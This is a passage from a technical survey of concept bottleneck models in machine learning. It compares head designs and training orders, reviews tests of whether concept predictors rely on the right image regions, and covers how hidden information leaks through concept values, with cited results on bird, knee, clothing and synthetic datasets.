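| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

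Training order made little difference on the knee data. The independent model's error varied by about 0.024 either way between training runs, which was more than it differed from the other two models' errors. On the bird data, joint training cut the species error by about four percentage points.

Sequential training did no better than independent training on the birds, so the mismatch was probably not the main problem there. A concept error of 3.4% means nearly four wrong values per photograph, which may make it hard for a head to tell 200 species apart, however it was trained.

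Joint training gave the highest concept error on the knees but the lowest on the birds. A likely reason is that, after the majority vote, a bird's species determines all its concept values, whereas a knee's grade does not determine its ten readings. On the birds, a network that gets better at predicting species can therefore also get better at predicting concepts.

Later work suggests that the good concept accuracy of the joint bird model depends on strong concept supervision. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained joint models on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, with ten yes-or-no concepts and five classes. They varied only λ:

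| λ | Task accuracy | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 51.6% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so at the lowest setting the concept names meant almost nothing, even though the predicted labels were nearly perfect. The builder has to measure concept accuracy at each λ, because label accuracy can be high even when concept accuracy is poor.

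On the birds, with λ = 1, their joint model identified 70.7% of species correctly and agreed with 95.7% of the concept annotations. In the clothing paper's bird experiment, the ordinary CBM identified 73.8% of species correctly, against 74.9% for a standard network, but its concept accuracy was only 80.9%. Koh and colleagues' joint model got 80.1% of species and 96.9% of concepts right. The studies used different training set-ups, so these results aren't evidence that models have become worse, but they do show that a model can nearly match a standard network on species while predicting concepts poorly.

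One might conclude that the concept predictor should always learn from concept labels alone. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give three reasons for hesitating:

- Concept labels do not rule out spurious correlations, such as a blue background that always accompanies wings.
- The labels can be noisy, especially if a language model produced them, and strict training copies the noise.
- Some concepts depend on the task. What counts as "large" or "damaged" may differ from one use to another.

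The first two show that separate training does not guarantee good concepts, but neither does joint training. Only the last is a reason to let the label shape the concepts.

### Linear layers, small networks and trees

Most published CBMs use a linear layer as the head. For the birds, it has one weight for each pair of concept and species, which makes 22,400 weights for 112 concepts and 200 species. Multiplying a weight by the concept's value shows how much that concept contributed to the species' score. But the weight stays the same whatever the values of the other concepts, so a linear head cannot express a rule such as "bone spurs matter only if the joint space is narrow".

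A small network can learn such rules, but people can't read them from its weights. They can only change the concept values and see how the label changes. On the knee data, Koh and colleagues replaced their three-layer head with a linear one and found similar task accuracy, although corrections helped less. A linear head is worth trying first, since the extra layers may add little accuracy.

A decision tree tests the concepts in sequence. It might test whether the joint space is narrow and, if so, whether there are bone spurs. A person can follow the path for any knee, and the same tree applies to all knees. Trees can express XOR, but they become hard to read when many concepts matter.

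All of this depends on the concept values. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) points out that the individual numbers in an embedding have no clear meaning. A decision tree built on embeddings might split on whether the third number in the vector for "yellow" is above 0.3, and a person can't learn anything from that.

Zhang and colleagues propose a head that stores one template per class, a list of 0s and 1s for the concepts that should be absent or present. It adds up the differences between the predicted values and each template, then picks the class with the smallest total. In their example, the template is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the predictions are 0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, so the distance is 1.4. The seventh concept accounts for 0.5 of that, more than any other, so the user can check it first. The head can also return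 several classes when several templates are close, or none when all are far away. A drawback of this simple design is that every concept counts equally.

### Rules written for each input

The Deep Concept Reasoner, or DCR, from Barbiero and colleagues, tries to combine the accuracy of embeddings with rules that people can read. Suppose the concepts are "soft", "round" and "yellow" and the class is "banana". For each concept, one small network takes the embedding and decides whether the concept is relevant to the class. Another decides whether the rule should require the concept or its absence. For a particular fruit, the result might be

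banana ⇔ not round AND yellow

with "soft" left out, since bananas can be soft or hard.

The model then applies the rule to the concept probabilities, not the embeddings. "Not" subtracts a value from 1, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. If "round" is 0.1 and "yellow" is 0.8, then "not round" is 0.9, and the score for "banana" is 0.8, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8. Gradients can pass through all these steps, so the rule-writing networks can learn from examples.

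On a task that asks for the sum of two handwritten digits, DCR reached 97.4% accuracy while learning its own rules. Four systems that had the correct rules from the start reached between 97.2% and 98.0%. DCR also outperformed linear heads and trees that used only concept probabilities. Its advantage was largest on tasks where the embeddings contained information that the probabilities lacked, reaching about 25% in ROC AUC, a standard measure of ranking quality.

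That advantage also weakens the separation between perception and reasoning. Because the embeddings determine the rule, two inputs with identical concept probabilities can get different rules and different labels. A person can see exactly how DCR applied a rule but not why it produced that rule.

DCR can generate a new rule that fits the concept predictor's error. In one synthetic task, the correct rule for class 1 is that all three concepts are true, and for class 0 that all three are false. When the concept predictor wrongly output "false, true, true" for an input of class 0, DCR generated the rule "class 1 if the first is false and the other two are true". A fixed head would have kept its rule, and the odd combination of concepts might have alerted a user.

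Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that a rule for one input does not describe the model's general behaviour. They approximate that behaviour by joining the rules from all training examples with "or". For the digit task, this gives the readable rule that the sum is 17 if one digit is 9 and the other is 8. A linear layer or a tree does not need this step, because it applies the same rule to every input.

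### Limiting which concepts can affect which labels

CREAM, the model from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, stores the designer's graph of permitted links as a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for each concept and a column for each label. A 0 removes that connection from the head. For example, the score for "T-shirt" can depend on "Tops" but not on "Shoes". A second table does the same for links between concepts, such as the one from "Clothes" to "Tops". When only one concept in a group can be true, the model makes the group's probabilities add up to 1.

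The first table shows which concepts could have affected a label, and so which values to check after a mistake. How strongly each concept counted depends on the head's weights, as in any linear head.

The restriction also affects how much extra information the concept values can pass to the head. Without the side channel and with no limits on the links from concepts to labels, CREAM reached 90.3% on the clothing task, well above the 60% ceiling. With the limits in place, accuracy fell to about 57%. An unrestricted head could use small variations in the "Shoes" value to tell a shirt from a T-shirt, and the table prevents this. Accuracy below the ceiling doesn't prove that no extra information gets through, but the head no longer gains much from it.

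On the birds, CREAM without a side channel identified 71.1% of the species correctly, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary CBM, but its concept accuracy was higher (85.7% compared with 80.9%). Training took about 2.4 times as long. The approach also needs someone who can draw the links correctly, since a missing link prevents the head from using a useful concept.

### Choosing a combination

The right combination depends on whether the concepts are complete, whether an expert can correct them during use, and how much of the rule people already know. None of these studies compared all the options on one dataset, so the recommendations below are starting points to test.

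| Situation | Concept values | Training order | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete concepts, known rule | Hard values or probabilities | Concept predictor only | The known rule, written in by hand |
| Complete concepts, unknown rule, expert available | Hard values or probabilities | Independent | Linear layer or tree |
| Complete concepts, unknown rule, no expert | Probabilities | Sequential; joint only if concept accuracy stays high | Linear layer first, then a small network |
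| Incomplete concepts, partly known rule, with or without an expert | Probabilities and a side channel that is often off in training | Joint, with λ chosen by concept accuracy | Restricted graph of permitted links |
| Incomplete concepts, unknown rule, expert available | Add the missing concepts if possible; otherwise embeddings with RandInt | Independent with the fuller set; joint with embeddings | Linear layer |
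| Incomplete concepts, unknown rule, no expert, accuracy comes first | Embeddings | Joint | Linear layer, or DCR if users need a rule for each case |
| Incomplete concepts, unknown rule, no expert, separation comes first | Hard values, accepting lower accuracy | Independent or sequential | Linear layer or tree |

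## Checking whether the concept predictor detects the concept itself

A network can correctly predict "black wing" without detecting the wing. It may be using the background, other concepts that usually accompany black wings, or the species. Concept accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the concepts are sound, although several of these recommendations rely on it for that.

A network can predict the concept values in the bird data without detecting the concepts themselves, because Koh and colleagues' majority vote gave every photograph of a species the same 112 values. The network can learn to recognise the species and output that species' list. Suppose it identifies 80% of the birds correctly and confuses the rest with similar species that share 85% of their values. Its concept accuracy would be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 97%, about what Koh and colleagues' joint model achieved.

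In such a network, the reasoning happens inside the concept predictor, which classifies the bird and then looks up its attributes. The head turns those attributes back into a species. Independent training doesn't prevent this, because the concept labels encode the species.

These class-level labels agree with what annotators recorded for individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs (Saralajew, 2026, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*). The joint model therefore matches the species' list more often than the annotators did. Annotators' mistakes explain some of the gap, but hidden body parts and unusual plumage probably contribute too. Classifiers that Saralajew trained on the individual annotations identified only about 37% of the species, so those annotations cannot account for the 80% that the joint model reached.

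Correlations between concepts offer another way to score well. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues calculate how far they can take a predictor. Suppose it gets some concepts exactly right, and these provide s clues to another concept, such as "if the head is black, so is the wing". Each clue applies to at least a share β of the images and, when it applies, is right with probability at least 1 − α. A predictor that uses only these clues can then achieve

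error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

The first term accounts for clues that give the wrong answer. The second is the chance that no clue applies, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that each apply to 30% of images and are right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08, so the predictor would be right at least 92% of the time without using any pixels of the wing.

### What saliency maps showed

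A *saliency map* marks the pixels that most affect one of a network's outputs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made these maps for a joint and an independent CBM. They used bird photographs on which both models had predicted the concept correctly. In both models, the map for wing pattern covered the whole bird. For leg colour, none of the three mapping methods they tried marked the leg. A sequential CBM has the same concept predictor as an independent one, so its maps would be the same.

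Training order did matter in another of their tests, which used knee models trained with only one concept each. For comparison, a head that received the concept's true value had an error on the grade between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The independent models did about as well (0.58 to 0.79), but the joint models' errors were only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single concept value must have carried extra information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only order that delivers the promised benefits of CBMs. Their bird maps suggest that even independent training isn't enough, since the independent model did not focus on the wing either.

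They also doubt the maps, suspecting that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. A map that covers the whole bird is ambiguous in any case, because a network may need the rest of the bird to find the wing. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) scores the comparison as the share of images in which the region a prediction is based on contains the annotated body part. This score is informative only if the region is small, since a region covering the whole bird always contains the wing.

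Some evidence suggests that maps can find the right region when the data force a network to use it. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained CBMs on pictures of three playing cards, with the individual cards as concepts and the poker hand as the label. When the card combinations varied and every picture had its own accurate labels, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. In a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over the three cards would give.

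In another version of the data, each type of hand always contained the same three cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than before, but for most concepts the relevance no longer fell mainly on the right card. For example, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could predict their labels without telling them apart. The four of clubs appeared in several combinations, and the network learned to locate it.

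Results on chest x-rays were mixed. For every concept, an average of less than 40% of the relevance fell inside the regions radiologists had outlined, even with separate labels for each image. Furby and colleagues used different mapping methods from the 2021 study, so their success with the cards does not validate the earlier bird maps.

### Changing the image instead of mapping it

Raman and colleagues change the image and measure how the concept prediction responds, rather than using saliency maps. They define a concept's *local region* as a smallest set of pixels that fully determines its value. For tail colour, this would be the tail. A predictor respects *locality* if it relies only on that region. The tests do not apply to concepts that depend on the whole image, such as its overall brightness.

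The harshest test, *locality leakage*, keeps the local region fixed and searches for the change elsewhere that alters the prediction most. (This is not leakage in the sense of extra information in the concept values, which needs measures of its own.) For an image x with k concepts, the score is

(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|

where x′ can be any image that matches x inside the local region of concept j. A score of 0 means that nothing outside the region matters, and 1 means that changes outside it can completely reverse every prediction.

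The second test compares real images that share the true value of a concept and records the largest difference between their predictions for that concept. Since the images can differ in every other way, this is close to a worst-case measure of concept accuracy. The third test hides part of the image. Hiding a concept's own region should change its prediction a lot, while hiding another concept's region should have little effect.

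They ran the tests on three datasets. The first consists of synthetic pictures with one to eight positions, each holding a square or a triangle. The shapes are independent, so a network has no correlations to exploit. The second is CUB, where they blacked out a circle around a body part, except for pixels closer to another part. The third is COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Its concepts are ten kinds of object, and a box around each object shows what to hide.

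The table gives the average change in the predicted concept probability. In each cell, the first number is for hiding the concept's own region and the second is for hiding another concept's region. The probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a range of possible vectors to express uncertainty.

| Model | Shapes | Birds | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
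| CEM | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

On the shapes, the ordinary CBM came close to the ideal. We would expect a change of 0.5 if a confident predictor became completely unsure. Yet it had a locality leakage of 1.00, the worst possible score. The two results are compatible because locality leakage measures whether someone could construct an image that misleads the model, and many neural networks are vulnerable to such images. Masking gives a better idea of which region the network normally relies on.

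In the bird photographs, hiding the part a concept describes had almost the same effect as hiding a different part. In one photograph, the mask covered the whole tail, yet the model still predicted the tail's colour with high confidence. Raman and colleagues suggest that it was using the colour of the chest. Training would have rewarded this, because the class-level labels include the tail's colour even for photographs that don't show the tail. The model might also have mistaken a black mask for a black tail, but masks in the dataset's average colour gave a similar pattern.

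Restricting concept scores to parts of the image may not solve the problem either. Saralajew examined local concept scores under class-level labels and found that the scores for body, wing and tail concepts relied on the bird's head as a proxy.

### Which architectures and training choices did better

The paper recommends CEMs and probabilistic CBMs because their locality leakage on the shapes was lower, at 0.72 and 0.64. The masking results do not support this advice. On the shapes, hiding the wrong shape changed both models' outputs almost as much as hiding the right one, and on the birds, neither mask changed them much. On the everyday scenes, the probabilistic CBM had a better ratio than the ordinary CBM, about three to one, but its output changed by only 0.024 when the object itself was hidden.

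The paper also recommends smaller networks. On the shapes, locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for seven-layer networks, although all of them predicted the concepts perfectly. Leakage still increased with depth when the researchers held the number of parameters constant. These were convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and the pattern did not hold for simple fully connected ones.

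Changes to training helped little. In an earlier version of the paper, independent and joint training both gave a locality leakage of 1.00. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on deliberately altered images could not bring it below about 0.6 without lowering accuracy. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) found that strong correlations make it more likely that a network cannot tell concepts apart, and reported promising first results from giving some training errors more weight. Raman and colleagues tried this by counting errors more heavily on images that show only one of two correlated concepts, but it did not reduce locality leakage, and it lowered accuracy on the birds.

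More varied training data looked more useful. In the second test, networks trained on half of the available concept combinations scored 0.06 on the eight-shape pictures and 0.14 on the birds and scenes, and networks trained on fewer combinations did worse. But removing combinations also removed training images, so some of the benefit may have come from having more data.

### Images in which paired concepts come apart

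Masking removes evidence about a concept, but a more direct test is to show the model evidence that contradicts the usual pattern, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make 38,400 such pictures. Each picture changes one attribute of one of 33 species. The paper then tested whether CBMs trained on CUB detected the new attribute and stopped predicting the old one.

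The last column below is the average of the other two. Random guessing would score 50% in that column, and so would a model that always answered "absent".

| Model and training labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% |
| Independent CBM, image-level | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53% |
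| Joint CBM, image-level | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47% |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% |

On ordinary CUB test photographs, the first two models had concept accuracies of about 97%. Some of the drop may come from using generated images, but people identified the attributes easily, and the researchers had chosen species whose generated pictures an existing bird classifier always recognised.

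Training on image-level labels made the models predict fewer attributes, both new and old, and raised the average only slightly. The playing-card labels were accurate and the combinations varied, which may explain why the playing-card results seem to conflict with this one. In CUB, for the 17 attributes that Bader and colleagues compared, only 57.5% of individual annotations marked an attribute as present in photographs of species that are supposed to have it. Most species also keep their usual combinations of attributes regardless of who labels the photographs.

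The CEM did best on this test even though CEMs hardly reacted to masking. A network may infer a masked crown from the rest of the bird and still respond when a visible crown has an unexpected colour, so one test cannot replace the other.

Using a vision-language model as the concept predictor does not avoid the problem. Bader and colleagues asked six such models to choose among the possible values of an attribute. The best model picked the new value 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The models picked the old value in 18% to 27% of cases, compared with about 9% expected by chance.

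### A procedure for checking a concept predictor

These tests suggest four checks. Each check needs a baseline from people who see the same altered images, because a predictor should not be expected to detect what people cannot see. None of the studies establishes a general pass mark, so the failure criteria are comparisons.

1. Hide the region where the concept lies, and separately hide an unrelated region of the same size. Use several mask colours. The concept predictor fails if both masks have about the same effect, or if it stays confident when the concept is no longer visible. Its prediction should move towards how common the concept is in the data, which need not be 50%.

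2. Hide everything except the concept's region. The predictor fails if its accuracy drops sharply while people can still identify the concept. It may only have lost the surroundings it needs to find the wing, so repeat the check with a wider margin, or with the rest of the image replaced by parts of other birds.

3. Test on images where concepts that usually occur together come apart. For knees, this could mean x-rays that show bone spurs but a normal joint space. Include cases where the concept is unexpectedly present and cases where it is unexpectedly absent, and average the two accuracies. A result near 50% is a failure, however high the accuracy on the full test set. So is a tendency to report the value that usually goes with the other concepts.

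4. Find images where class-level and image-level labels disagree, and have careful annotators settle what each image shows. The predictor fails if it usually gives the class-level value when the image shows otherwise. Then train a second predictor on accurate image-level labels and repeat the first three checks. If the second one does much better, the labels were a large part of the problem. If it doesn't, the training data probably contain too few combinations of concepts.

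The third check should usually count most, since it shows whether the predictor relies on the concept or on the features that usually accompany it when only one of them is present. It also takes little work when a dataset has image-level labels, because a builder only has to select test images where this happens. CUB's class-level labels don't identify such images within a species, so Bader and colleagues had to generate them.

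### When inferring a concept is legitimate

One could reply that failing the masking checks is no defect, because the visible parts of a bird are useful evidence about the hidden ones. A birdwatcher who sees a Blue Jay's head can say that its tail is blue even if a branch hides the tail, and doctors also use one finding to judge another. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) notes that people use relationships between concepts to solve problems, and finds that current concept-based models capture these relationships poorly.

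The reply is right as long as the correlations are stable and the user only wants the most likely value. If nearly every Blue Jay in the images the model is used on has a blue tail, inferring the tail's colour from the head will usually be right, and in a blurred photograph it may work better than relying on the tail alone.

Inferring a concept from others that usually accompany it fails for rare combinations, where it gives the usual answer instead of the true one. Users may need the concepts most in these cases. A doctor who already knows that bone spurs tend to accompany a narrowed joint space learns little from a model that infers one from the other, and could be misled about a patient who has only one of the two.

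It also fails when people want to correct the model. If the concept predictor mistakes a blackbird for a crow and outputs the crow's list of values, many of them can be wrong for the same reason. Correcting the wing value leaves the other errors in place. The 112 values may look like separate observations that support one another, but they all come from a single guess about the species.

Correlations can change in new settings, which creates a further problem. For example, concept errors were higher on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds changed. Bone spurs and joint-space narrowing may appear together less often at a hospital that treats different patients, even if each looks the same on an x-ray.

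The birdwatcher can also say that she inferred the tail's colour without seeing it. A CBM outputs "blue tail: 0.95" whether the tail is visible or inferred. Raman and colleagues also object to such inferences, because they weaken the separation between concepts and labels. A builder who wants to use correlations can move them from the concept predictor to a later, visible step. The predictor would output only what the image shows, with "not visible" as a possible output, and the next step would infer the tail's colour from the head. If a user corrected the head, the model could then update the tail too. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* gives some support for this approach, since its algorithm uses relationships between concepts to make corrections more effective.

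## Finding and removing hidden information in concept values

A concept predictor that detects the wing itself and is always right can still leak information about the species through differences in its "black wing" score.

### A constructed example

Take a yes-or-no concept C and a yes-or-no label Y. Each is true half the time, and they are independent, so knowing C is no help in guessing Y. Suppose a concept predictor outputs one of four values:

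| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C = 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the outer values, 0.9 and 0.1, occur only when Y = 1. A head that computes the distance from 0.5 therefore predicts every label correctly, even though the concept is unrelated to the label.

Joint training can favour this arrangement. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. For the concept, that is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 half the time and −ln 0.7 = 0.357 the other half, which averages 0.231 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A predictor that always output exactly 1 or 0 would have no concept loss, but its head would have to guess the label, at a cost of ln 2 = 0.693. With weight λ on the concept loss, the joint losses are:

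leaking values: 0 + 0.231λ

perfect values: 0.693 + 0

The leaking values win whenever λ is below about 3. For their bird model, Koh and colleagues used 0.01.

A larger λ doesn't rule out leakage, because the predictor can move the values closer together. If it uses 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, and 0.01 and 0.02 instead of 0.1 and 0.3, the average concept loss is only 0.015, and leaking lowers the total loss for any λ below about 46. Leaking this way is harder in practice because the head must learn to respond to much smaller differences.

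Rounding the values to 0 and 1 returns the head's accuracy to chance. A linear head is only a partial safeguard, because it can still apply a single threshold to the values, for example at 0.8, and get three of the four cases right.

### Leakage after separate training

The predictor in this example leaks because joint training rewards it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept values can also leak without this reward. They removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained a network to predict two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values could not help predict anything. They then froze the network and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using its two probabilities. The head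 reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, since half the digits were odd.

It could do this because the probabilities varied from image to image. A probability depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between yes and no, so it also carries information about where the image lies among all the others. The values for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most, and an image's position along that direction is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

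Freezing the concept predictor before training the head therefore does not prevent leakage. Independent training offers more protection, because the head learns from true concept values. In the digit experiment, a head trained this way would have received only zeros and could not have learned to tell odd digits from even ones. The predicted probabilities would still contain the extra information, and a new head trained on them could learn to use it.

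How much hidden information reaches the head also depends on the form of the concept values. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' demonstrations, each data point had two features and belonged to one of three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. Predicted concepts gave 95.9% when the head received unbounded numbers and 89.5% when a sigmoid limited them to between 0 and 1, even though the concept predictor picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time. A network trained directly on the two features reached 99.3%. The 95.9% figure overstates how well the concepts explain the label, because much of that accuracy came from the raw features passing through.

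### Why extra capacity and decorrelation fell short

If a concept is missing from the list, one might give the model a separate place to store the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on points with three independent coordinates. Each concept indicates whether one coordinate is positive, and the label is 1 if at least two coordinates are positive.

They first trained a joint CBM on only two of the three concepts. Those two determine the label when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the label depends on the third, so their true values allow at most 75% accuracy. (The paper gives the maximum as about 83%, but going through the cases gives 75%, which is also what a network trained on the true values achieved.) The CBM exceeded 90% at every λ of 0.1 or less. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the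 chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Adding a third, unlabelled number to the bottleneck reduced this to about 0.69. The figure for a CBM trained on all three concepts was about 0.65, so the extra number removed more than half, but not all, of the excess. The number also did not reliably represent the third concept. Its AUC for that concept averaged 0.4 and varied by 0.4 between runs. Part of that variation may only reflect differences in sign, because an AUC near 0 means that the number encodes the concept with its sign reversed, and training does not fix the sign of an unlabelled number.

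*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) links leakage to cases where the concepts do not capture everything in the input that matters for the label. In the model trained on all three concepts, the concepts did capture all of this and were independent, yet each concept's value still predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6. Completing the concept set therefore reduces leakage but does not necessarily eliminate it.

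*Concept whitening*, a different remedy, removes the correlations between a network's internal features and rotates them so that each concept lines up with one feature. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to a task with the digits 1 to 6, where the label is whether the digit is below 4. The result passed all three of the method's own purity checks, but a small network given any single feature could predict whether the digit was a 1, a 2 or a 3 with over 95% accuracy.

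The checks missed this because they summarise each feature as one number, while later layers receive a grid of numbers for each feature. Removing correlation also does not make two quantities independent. In the constructed example, the average concept value is 0.5 for both labels, so the value and the label are uncorrelated, yet the value completely determines the label.

Mahinpei and colleagues advise treating leakage as a sign that the concepts need work. They imagine a shop whose customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. About half of the grapefruit and half of the apples sell, so the concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't help predict sales. If soft values for those concepts predict sales anyway, an expert could look for the extra information in those values and split the concepts into "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple". The new concepts determine whether a fruit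 sells, so the head no longer needs the extra information.

### Measuring leakage

The simplest test is to train the same head on the true concept values. If predicted values give better labels than true ones, they must contain information beyond the concepts, as in the clothing model that scored 91.2% when its concepts allowed only 60%. True values are a better comparison than rounded predictions, because rounding also discards the predictor's real uncertainty about the concepts.

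This test can't detect leakage when the concept set is complete, because the predicted values together can't beat the true ones, however much each one leaks. In the bird data with majority-vote labels, the 112 true values already identify the species, so a "black wing" value that encodes the species would add nothing to the total. Finding this leakage requires examining the values one at a time.

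Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores that do this. *Concept-task leakage* is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with its true value. *Inter-concept leakage* is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. Apart from scaling, and with I for mutual information, they are

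task leakage = average over concepts of [I(ĉⱼ;Y) − I(cⱼ;Y)]

inter-concept leakage = average over pairs of [I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)]

In the constructed example, the predicted value carries one bit about the label and the true value carries none, so task leakage is one bit. Inter-concept leakage rises when, for example, the values for wing and belly colour both encode the species. It also rises when a predictor infers wing colour from belly colour, so a high score could have either cause.

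With true values, one can calculate mutual information by counting how often each combination occurs. Predicted values are continuous and rarely repeat, so Parisini and colleagues use the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each image, it finds the few nearest images on both quantities together, then counts how many images fall within that distance on each quantity alone. If the quantities are unrelated, many images are close on one and far apart on the other, so the counts are high. Low counts indicate a strong relationship. These estimates become less reliable as the number of dimensions grows, which is a problem for embeddings because they have many dimensions.

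Parisini and colleagues treat hard values as free of leakage by definition. Embedding models leaked substantially in every setting they tried, probably because a vector has more room for extra information than a single number, as Almudévar and colleagues explain. The two scores also predicted how well a model would respond when someone corrected its concepts.

Almudévar and colleagues instead measure how much a model's internal representation reveals about properties that are not on the concept list. They train one classifier to predict such a property from the true concepts alone, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the representation together. The score is how much less uncertain the second classifier is than the first, as a share of the total uncertainty about that property. This requires annotations for the unlisted properties, so it suits benchmarks rather than everyday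 use.

### What a low score can hide

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) computed both scores from Parisini and colleagues on synthetic pictures of robots. A known rule classifies each robot as a "Glorp" or a "Drent" from features of its body, such as the shape of its feet. The concept list named six kinds of foot but omitted four others, which appeared on 40% of the test robots.

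The leakage scores below come from a single training run of each model, and the accuracies are averages over ten.

| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% |

The two models that leaked most were also the most accurate, as one would expect if the extra information makes up for missing concepts. The difference between their leakage scores is small and could easily change in another run.

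The energy-based model has almost no leakage, but it is not the best separated of the four. It learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. Until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image, so its concept values, like a multi-task network's, don't need to carry information about the label. But it does much worse on Almudévar and colleagues' measure. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects in a room, its representation removed 47.1% of the uncertainty about unlisted properties that help predict the label, compared with 45.5% for an ordinary network and 18.1% for a CBM.

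A builder should therefore first confirm that the label depends on the concept values. Even then, scores for single concepts and pairs can miss information that several values carry jointly. For example, the small deviations in one value might follow a coin toss, while those in another follow the same toss when Y = 0 and its opposite when Y = 1. Neither value alone predicts the label, and the two are independent, so both kinds of score are zero, but a head that compares the values still gets every label right.

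Skirzyński and colleagues also tested how the head uses the values. They rounded the predicted concept values to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change any of the model's answers, so a head that uses only the answers should produce the same label.

An ordinary CBM trained on the incomplete list passed, with no change in accuracy. Its task leakage of 0.052 was therefore information that the values carried but the head did not use. The embedding model's accuracy on the altered robots fell by 18.0 percentage points. A CBM whose concept labels came from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, lost 11.3 points when its concept values were replaced with its own answers and 14.7 when they were replaced with the true ones, so most of the harm came from erasing the other information in the values.

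This test can overstate leakage, since rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, and Skirzyński and colleagues altered the robots whose labels were most likely to change if someone checked the concepts. But the test takes little work and needs no concept annotations, so a builder can run it on any model that allows corrections.

### Hard and autoregressive bottlenecks

Rounding concept values is the most direct way to remove leakage. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) found that training the head on probabilities improves label predictions but corrupts the concept predictions and makes corrections less useful. They argue that leaking models have an advantage because the alternatives use too few concepts and their concept predictors are not expressive enough. They add a side channel to make up for the missing concepts. The lack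 of expressiveness calls for a predictor that accounts for how concepts occur together.

Most predictors estimate each concept separately. A blurred photograph might equally well show a crow, with black wings and a black bill, or a gull, with grey wings and a yellow bill, so each of these values gets a probability of 0.5. If the model then samples a hard value for each concept independently, half of the results will be combinations that neither bird has, such as black wings with a yellow bill.

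An *autoregressive* predictor estimates the concepts in order, each one given the image and the values already chosen:

p(c₁, …, c_k | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

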